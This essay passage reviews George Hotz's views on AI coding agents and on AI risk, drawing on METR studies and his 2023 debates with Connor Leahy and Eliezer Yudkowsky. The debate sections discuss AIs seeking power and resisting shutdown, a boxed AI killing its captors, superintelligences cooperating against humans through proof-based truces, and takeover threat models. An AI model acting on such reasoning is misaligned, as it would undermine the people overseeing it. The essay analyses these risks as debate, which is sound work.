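He also cited a trial in which AI made programmers feel more productive but slowed them down. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers for 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.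 Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it.

Random assignment makes the measured slowdown much better evidence than the programmers' impressions, and the gap between the two is a good reason to distrust anyone's account of their own productivity. But the trial had only 16 people, who knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little to what they knew. Hotz wrote that AI makes "you" slower, but the trial provides no evidence about beginners or people new to a project.

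METR's later results suggest a speedup instead. In February 2026 it reported that, in a follow-up study with newer tools, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They may also understate the speedup, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The models worked alone on tasks with checkable answers, so the result doesn't measure how much time a programmer saves at work. But a figure from early 2025 clearly can't be used to judge the tools of late 2026.

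### From slop to surrender

Hotz tried agents for six months and at first became more hostile to them. "Agents cannot program," he wrote in *The Eternal Sloptember*, on his blog the singularity is nearer. The title combines "slop", meaning careless AI output, with an old internet joke about newcomers who never stop arriving. He had used agents to write parts of tinygrad and to figure out how a USB chip worked, and each time he suspected he could have done it faster and better himself. He found that an agent made most of its progress at the start, and after that he was pulling "a slot machine lever" in the hope that it would finish the job.

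He expected large organizations to suffer most. He argued that good programmers notice when an agent's work is bad, but the weakest ones don't, and the weakest are the ones producing ten times as much code as before. For example, if ten people each write a tenth of a company's code and the worst of them starts writing ten times as much, that person now writes 53% of it. Reviewers would also find the faults harder to spot, because neat syntax and good grammar no longer show that the author was careful.

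The argument depends on companies accepting whatever their weakest programmers submit. A company that tests and reviews code properly can reject bad code, although reviewing takes time. Hotz also doubted that models of this kind would ever be able to program, and placed himself in the "LeCun/Marcus camp". The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* explains that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that LLMs will ever become truly intelligent.

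Hotz partly retreated in *I love LLMs, I hate hype*. He had installed a coding agent on his Linux machine with GLM-5.2, and it set up a program the way he liked from a single English instruction. Galstian, a technical writer at Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, reported that Hotz now thought he had probably been too harsh. Hotz was getting "some boost from the models" and improving with practice, but he still asked where the magical new software was. That is a reasonable challenge to claims of tenfold gains, though it would miss the small programs that people write for themselves and never publish.

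In November he conceded much more. *AI is Now Smarter than Me* describes three cases in which models outperformed him. GPT-6.2 Astra often wrote a better solution than he would for a small block of code. It was also the only one of several models he tested to pass every hidden test on a course assignment, with code a third as long as that of three competitors. Google's Gemini Neon became the first model to beat him at writing GPU kernels, which tinygrad exists to generate. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 directed a group of other Claude models that built a server, which performed better than anything he could have written in the time.

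Hotz had assumed that models trained on mediocre code would stay mediocre. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he wrote. In all his examples, a computer can score the result by running tests or measuring speed. They refute his claim that agents cannot program, but they don't resolve his worry about large organizations, which concerned code that passes its tests and is still hard to build on. A speed benchmark doesn't measure how hard code is to build on.

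### The perpetual underclass

Programmers have reason to worry about their future if agents can do their work. Some people in the AI industry talk of a "perpetual underclass". They say that once AI does all the paid work, its owners will stay rich and everyone else will stay poor, so there is little time left to join the owners. Hotz mocked this deadline in the title of "You have three minutes to escape the perpetual underclass", posted on 17 January 2026. In a Hacker News thread about the post, copied by frontpage, readers understood him to mean that big technology companies would make everyone's lives miserable and that their employees should stop helping them.

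The title of the March 2026 essay *Every minute you aren't running 69 agents, you are falling behind* (geohot, 2026) is ironic too. In lines quoted in a reader's digest, Hotz described AI as "simply the continuation of the exponential of progress". He wrote that people whose jobs consist of creating complexity for others "will be found out", and that everyone else should avoid zero-sum games, in which one person gains only what another loses. "Go create value for others and don't worry about the returns," he advised. He also wrote that anyone who creates more value than they consume is "welcome in any well operating community", a line that theoldmanandthescreen singled out for praise in *Riff*.

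Falling prices support Hotz on one point, that being late to AI tools is not much of a handicap. If the price of a given capability drops 13-fold a year, someone who waits a year can get today's AI for about a thirteenth of the price. But the fear of an underclass is mainly about wages and ownership, and cheap tools don't remove it.

Hotz's essays on profit also undermine his advice about work. He argues that a lab can create enormous value and keep almost none of it, because competitors offer the same thing for less. Similarly, a translator may be as useful as ever and still lose the job when software translates for almost nothing. Employers pay what it costs to get the work done, which can be far less than the work is worth to them. Hotz's condition that the community be "well operating" presumably excludes places where this leaves people destitute, but most people can't choose where they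 live on that basis.

Commenters on the January post made a more personal objection, that it was easy for Hotz to tell others to leave after he had worked at Facebook, Google and Twitter himself. One wrote that "opt out of capitalism" doesn't work for someone who has a family to feed, and that Hotz didn't acknowledge that his readers might lack his safety net. The same commenter conceded that he was addressing people already at big technology companies, who may well have savings. Another pointed out that Hotz had grown up without much money and had never stayed long at those companies. His history makes the advice less hypocritical, but it is still just as hard to follow for someone who can't go a few months without pay.

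An employee of one of the companies asked what a good alternative would be, since Google DeepMind would not close if a tenth of its staff resigned. The replies suggested unions, strikes and stronger labour laws, which all need many people to act together, whereas Hotz's advice is for individuals.

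## The arguments that recur in his debates with Leahy and Yudkowsky

Hotz had worked out most of his views on AI risk well before the essays of 2025 and 2026. In August 2023 he defended them in two debates of about 90 minutes each. He debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety start-up Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. On 15 August he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for many years that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone.

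Hotz, Leahy and Yudkowsky agree on a good deal. Hotz moved to Berkeley in 2014 and turned up at MIRI's office asking to join what he called its cult. He told Leahy that he agreed with Yudkowsky on everything short of bombing data centres. He expects machines to pass human intelligence, and he thinks intelligence is dangerous. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the debate with Yudkowsky produced more argument than understanding because the debaters never isolated their disagreements.

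### The farmer and the chickens

Hotz opened his debate with Leahy by describing a chicken farm, where one farmer rules many chickens. He said the farmer rules because he is more intelligent, not because he is bigger, since farmers rule cows too. Hotz feared a world in which "a single person or a small group of people" has a superintelligence and he doesn't, though he said he was not afraid to live among superintelligences. He argued that if governments let only trusted companies have powerful AI, he would be in the same position as the chickens.

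He had said much the same in June, in Latent Space's interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023). He saw "a decent chance" that AI kills 95% of people, but he blamed the owners of the machines. He thought neither the companies that own the computers nor governments were on people's side, and that this should worry people more than the usual question of whether a computer obeys its owner. He also said that he founded the tiny corp after watching Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testify to Congress, because he feared that the government would restrict access to compute. He expressed the same fear in his funding post of May 2023 and again in his November 2026 post about models that outperform him.

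Hotz's remedy is for everyone to have an AI. His own would sit in his room and protect him from manipulation, including propaganda and ordinary spam.

Leahy shared the fear of concentrated power. He thought an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than one that wiped people out. But he doubted that anyone would manage to get an obedient one. He argued that unless researchers first solve some very hard technical problems, superintelligences will deal with one another and ignore people, just as a farmer who no longer needs food has no reason to keep chickens.

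Leahy then challenged Hotz to build a version of Meta's Llama that nobody could trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't. He argued that loyalty and resistance to tricks are separate properties, and that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. The distinction is reasonable, but his argument undermines his plan, because a loyal AI on a home computer would, by his own rule, lose to the much larger models attacking it from data centres.

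Hotz and Leahy also disagreed about releasing powerful AI to everyone. Hotz accepted that murderous cultists would get it too. He compared such a release to Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which he considers a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy asked him to imagine a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and nobody could defend against. Hotz replied that in such a world everyone is dead whatever the policy. Leahy objected that Hotz was choosing his policy by assuming that defence works. Leahy had the stronger argument, because attackers might have the advantage for only a few years, until defenders catch up, and delaying the release could then save many lives.

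CyberScoop has since reported, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September 2026. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. This supports Leahy's warning about bad actors, although the resold access shows that they can get hold of closed models too. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defence therefore works so far when people practise it, but nobody has yet had to defend against the kind of weapon Leahy described.

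Paliskara and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something closer to Hotz's remedy. They simulated four settings in which people share resources, and groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This could happen if, for example, ten agents each tried to catch the most fish for their owners and emptied a lake that a single agent would have rationed. The result is evidence against the hope that personal AIs will together produce a good outcome for everybody. It doesn't address Hotz's main fear, because he doubts that whoever owns the single agent would let it serve everyone fairly.

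### Control and tyranny

Hotz told Leahy that alignment wasn't a hard problem, because an AI on your own computer, running your own software, is on your side. Later he said he didn't believe in alignment at all. The two statements are consistent if he meant different things by the word. He thought it was easy to build a program that does what its owner wants by default, but impossible to guarantee that something far more intelligent than people will go on caring about them. He also asked whose values such an AI was supposed to have.

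Leahy, following Yudkowsky, defined alignment as whatever problem, once solved, makes it a good idea to switch on a superintelligence. Hotz complained that this was like defining democracy as the good thing. He had a point, since an engineer couldn't work out what to build from that definition.

Leahy argued that a powerful AI would tend to seek money and compute, and try to stay switched on, even if nobody had asked it to, because these things help with almost any goal. In the same way, a chess program will normally swap a pawn for a queen without being told to collect queens, because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. Hotz first answered that people want power because evolution made them fight for it, and that AI has no such history. A few minutes later he accepted that a strong enough optimizer will seek power, but argued that other AIs would stop it from getting any. From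 then on his case for safety depended on how AIs treat one another.

Hotz's plan for his own AI was to "treat it as an equal, and hope for the best", and he promised to lobby for its rights. He expected an AI kept in a box to resent its captors and kill them. Leahy replied that an AI would not care how nice anyone had been to it unless somebody had worked out how to make it care. He wanted that technical problem solved, and thought Hotz and other clever people could do it in about ten years.

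To gain time, Leahy wanted a temporary limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Hotz objected that a pause isn't safe either, because the world is already full of nuclear weapons. He compared the choice to one about comma.ai's device, which he argued shouldn't be banned over one crash if five would have happened without it. People can count crashes, but Hotz had no comparable figures to show that AI would prevent more disasters than it caused.

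Hotz's deeper objection was political. He thought a group of people who all know one another could agree not to build a doomsday machine, but that the whole world could do so only through "some unbelievable degree of tyranny", which he would rather die than accept. Leahy described coordination as a technology that people have improved over time. His example was a video of a politician screaming in a rival's face in parliament without anyone throwing a punch. Hotz attributed such restraint to fear of the state.

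Leahy's position has some historical support. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world tyrant to force them. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and a country that gives up advanced AI has no comparable substitute.

The two men also wanted to avoid different things. Leahy asked why, if tyranny was so bad, Hotz didn't live in Somalia, where the state is weak. Hotz admitted that he preferred America and compared himself to a tiger that stays in the zoo because the food is good. He thought this kind of comfort would end in wireheading, the fear from his 2022 letter. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz* (2023), he called it the most obvious way for humanity to end. He told Leahy that mass wireheading would be worse than a war that killed everyone. Someone with that ranking will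 accept a much higher risk of extinction than Leahy would to avoid central control, even if they agree on every probability.

Hotz did support some regulation, however. He proposed that no organization hold more than a fixed share of the world's compute, perhaps 20%. He was thinking of the "51 percent attack" on a cryptocurrency, in which anyone with most of the computing power can rewrite the record of payments. Enforcing this cap would require somebody who can count the world's chips and take them from the richest companies. If Hotz thinks a government could enforce the cap without tyranny, he has less reason to think Leahy's limit would require tyranny.

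Hotz "kind of" agreed with a limit on training, though he thought the limit Leahy proposed was far too low. He wasn't scared of language models, because they learned from human writing. He would be more worried by a system as capable as GPT-4 that had learned without human examples, as DeepMind's program MuZero learned board games by playing against itself. Frontier labs have since moved part of the way toward such a system. They still begin with human text, but then train models by trial and error on tasks a computer can score.

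In November 2026, Hotz began to take the danger more seriously, but he kept the political half of his argument and still expected a real pause to centralize power. The debate didn't establish whether alignment is possible, because each man offered only his judgement.

### Slow and predictable

A *fast takeoff*, or "foom", is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or months. Hotz told Leahy he couldn't see how one would happen. Leahy thought it unlikely but possible, if some undiscovered algorithm needs no more compute than a phone has. Hotz believed algorithms could be ten times better but not a million times better, and running a company had taught him that even a great discovery would take ten years to turn into products. He made the same argument from chip production and shipping times in his July 2026 post about the cult of intelligence.

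Hotz argued against Yudkowsky that timing matters, because politicians need to know whether superintelligence is one year away or a thousand, and because a slow arrival would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky answered that the end point is much easier to predict than the date, and that the people working on alignment wouldn't solve it even with the extra time. He also said that a disaster doesn't require foom, because people would lose control of the future if AIs became far more capable than them, however gradually that happened.

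*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's post, fairly criticizes both men. Hotz was right that timelines matter, but he treated not knowing the date as evidence that it was decades away. Yudkowsky was wrong to skip over foom, the rapid self-improvement of AI, as if they agreed about it. A slow rise in AI capability gives people warning and a chance to correct mistakes, which is valuable even if it guarantees nothing.

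The next day Hotz quantified his forecast in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hotz, 2023). He estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of compute and its people had 160,000, or 20 PFLOPS for each of eight billion brains. Machine compute would therefore have to double about 16 times to match human compute. Factories were adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he expected it to double every four years, which puts the date when machines catch up in the late 2080s.

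That calculation leaves out compounding. If production grows along with the total, as Hotz assumed, growth of 25% a year doubles the total in about 3.1 years, and machines catch up in the early 2070s. The growth rate was probably much too low as well. The cluster that xAI switched on in 2024 had about 0.1 zettaflops, a fifth of what he thought the whole world added in a year.

Totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. Yudkowsky argued that people are bad at combining their brainpower. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team open to anyone in the world who wanted to vote on its moves. Hotz thought the team would have won with more practice, but no team of people, however large or well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish.

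Hotz expected machines to take over work gradually until the economy doubled every two years, which he thought "awesome". In the debate he had guessed that AIs would use up the rest of the solar system before they came for people's atoms, perhaps in a thousand years. These two forecasts conflict. Everything people have made weighs roughly 10^15 kilograms, and the Moon, Mercury, Mars, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids together weigh about 10^24, which is a billion times as much, or 30 doublings. If the use of material also doubled every two years, reaching that mass would take 60 years. Waste heat would slow the process, but the forecasts would still conflict.

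He also argued that nature limits intelligence, writing that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. His own figures suggest that the brain is far from that limit. At body temperature, 20 watts, the brain's power consumption, could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or more than 300,000 for each of the 2 × 10^16 operations he credits it with. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the brain would use over 300 times the minimum energy. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that it uses about a million times the minimum.

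Hotz also argued that some searches are too hard even for a superintelligence. He said it won't crack AES, a standard encryption method, and he thought inventing tiny diamond robots at the first attempt would be similarly hard. But cryptographers designed AES to lack the shortcuts that problems in nature often have. Predicting a protein's shape, for example, looked like a hopeless search until DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it. Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold needed experimental data, and Yudkowsky replied that it needed only data that already existed.

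METR's results from November 2026 are the best test so far of "slow and predictable". METR uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a model completes half the time. On its largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. That progress may be predictable, but it is hard to call it slow. From 27 hours, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, halfway through the ten years in which Hotz had told Yudkowsky there would be no superintelligence.

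This is still not a fast takeoff. Models took twenty months to get from hour-long tasks to 27-hour tasks, with people directing the research and companies buying far more compute. In a takeoff, AI's own research would make each doubling shorter than the last, without people having to add more money or chips. The doubling time has shortened since METR first estimated it at about seven months in March 2025, which is how a takeoff might begin. But bigger budgets and better training methods could also have shortened it, and the trend line doesn't show which of these was the cause.

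### Would AIs trust one another?

If everyone has a powerful AI, safety in Hotz's view depends on the AIs not joining forces against people. Leahy asked why they wouldn't, and Hotz replied that they would pursue different goals, as political parties do, so if one faction wanted to wipe people out, another would oppose it. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Hotz was delighted that they had found a specific question to disagree about, whether two AIs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that he was "99% sure this is impossible" for complex systems in the real world with limited time.

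Suppose two AIs have agreed to a truce, and each must decide once, in secret, whether to keep it. The numbers are what each AI gains.

| | B keeps the truce | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the truce** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the truce, A gains 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping it. If B attacks, A gains 1 by attacking and nothing by keeping the truce. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both attack and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had kept the truce.

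Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would have every reason to look for a way out of this trap and would be clever enough to find one. One way is to let each read the other's code. Suppose each AI follows the rule "keep the truce only if the other's code is identical to mine". Two such AIs with identical code both keep the truce, so each gets 3, and the outcome where one gets 5 and the other gets 0 can't occur. But this rule fails if the programs differ by even a single character.

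MIRI's researchers found a more robust rule, which is to keep the truce if you can prove that the other side will keep it with you. Two programs that follow this rule will keep the truce, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both keep the truce". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and keep the truce, so the statement is true. The theorem then guarantees that a proof exists. Against a program that always attacks, no such proof exists, so a program following the rule attacks too and gets 1 instead of 0.

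Hotz accepted the result for the simple programs in MIRI's paper, but not for AIs in general. He expected real AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can prove much about. He also wrote that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

His defenders in later discussions added that an AI can show one program and run another. Reading the code helps only if you can tell that it will make the decision. Small negotiating programs could get around unreadable AIs, since each side would need to understand only the other's negotiator, but the AI behind the negotiator still has to obey it. Special chips can sign a statement of what software they are running, as phones do, if both sides trust the chipmaker. Another proposal is to send a program that finishes in ten seconds on the real hardware and would take twenty in a simulation. Even if that worked,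 it would show only what one machine is running, and there could be a second machine with weapons attached.

Hotz therefore has good reason to doubt that AIs could prove their honesty. But his argument needs the stronger claim that they won't cooperate, and the one-shot game is the case that favours him most. If A and B expect to meet again, each can threaten never to trust a traitor again. With the payoffs above, keeping the truce is then at least as good as breaking it whenever the chance of another meeting is 50% or more, and neither AI has to read any code. Hotz told Leahy that people team up mainly to take advantage of somebody else, and if AIs did the same, humans would be an obvious target.

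Hotz also had to explain why people would survive among warring AIs. He told Yudkowsky that he would fight back with his own AI and that Jupiter was an easier source of material. When Patel asked why the AIs wouldn't come for people afterwards, Hotz said that it would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky compared hoping to play superintelligences off against one another to designing a perpetual motion machine. He argued that no arrangement of them, however complicated, can produce a good future if none of them wants one. That argument assumes that none of the AIs is aligned, and Hotz also believes that nothing much smarter than people would be. On that assumption, Yudkowsky's conclusion is more plausible, because a war between superintelligences would be dangerous for everyone nearby.
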